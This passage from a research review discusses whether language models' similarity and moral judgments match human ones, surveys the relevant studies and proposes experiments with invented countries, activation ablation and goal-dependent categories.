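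Another test is to change a few words in a way that should change the answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) did this with moral judgments. The models matched people on 30 published scenarios but missed many changes in meaning when the researchers reworded the scenarios. For example, people thought it was unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, and the models overlooked distinctions like this. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and Centaur, so newer models might do better.

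Invented countries would make a good test for similarity. Researchers could describe one country with twelve facts and another with four, ask the model to rate how similar each is to the other, and then swap the descriptions. A model that compares features should reverse its asymmetry, while one that relies on what people have written about real countries would have no such writing to draw on. People would have to rate the same descriptions, since the human asymmetry may not appear with invented countries either.

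Even a model that passed could use its features differently from people. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest changing or removing particular activations to see whether stated similarity shifts as predicted. For instance, if the part of Llama's activations that tracks edit distance causes the test-tube errors, removing it should make the model choose 791 more often. Such a result would identify a process in the model, but researchers would still need human experiments to establish that people use a similar one.

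### What researchers have not tested

No published study appears to compare how people and current language models judge the similarity of the same pairs with and without a stated goal. The closest human data are in *SCRIBE* (2026), where language models estimate the properties of a concept in a given sentence. People rated how strongly concepts had certain properties, both alone and in sentences meant to strengthen or weaken that link, and their ratings shifted systematically. For example, a sentence about movers could make weight a more prominent property of a piano. One could calculate similarities from these ratings, but people rated one concept at a time and did not judge the similarity of pairs.

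There is even less work on ad hoc categories. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) classifies images by a chosen context, such as the action they show, but doesn't compare the results with human similarity judgments. Dracheva, Jiang and Anderson (2025), in *Predicting Ad Hoc Categories with Word Embeddings*, describe a student project that compares human responses with fastText, whose embeddings can't change with the goal. *LECAT* (2026) tests whether language models apply category knowledge appropriately in different contexts, but it measures the probability they assign to a feature as the completion of a text, not their similarity judgments.

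How other options affect these models' similarity judgments is also largely untested. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, by Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, examined the attraction effect and three related effects in GPT models, but it tested choices between options, not similarity ratings. For images, the histology database of Del Sordo and colleagues could help, since the AI systems in it are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

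Most of the models in the direct tests are also old. The newest model in the country ratings is GPT-4, and the newest in the number ratings are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison of size and kind used open models with at most 27 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 was given the THINGS test, but it wasn't told in which respect to judge similarity. GPT-4o made few errors with the test tubes, which is a reason not to assume that the other failures persist in newer models.

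In Anthony's thesis, naming an ad hoc category affected people's ratings much less when they explained their answers. This result is a suitable human baseline for testing how a stated goal affects a model's ratings. Researchers could give a current model the same pairs with and without the category name, and ask it either to answer at once or to reason first. The model's results may well differ from people's, because *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* found that step-by-step reasoning can make a model's choices more sensitive to context.
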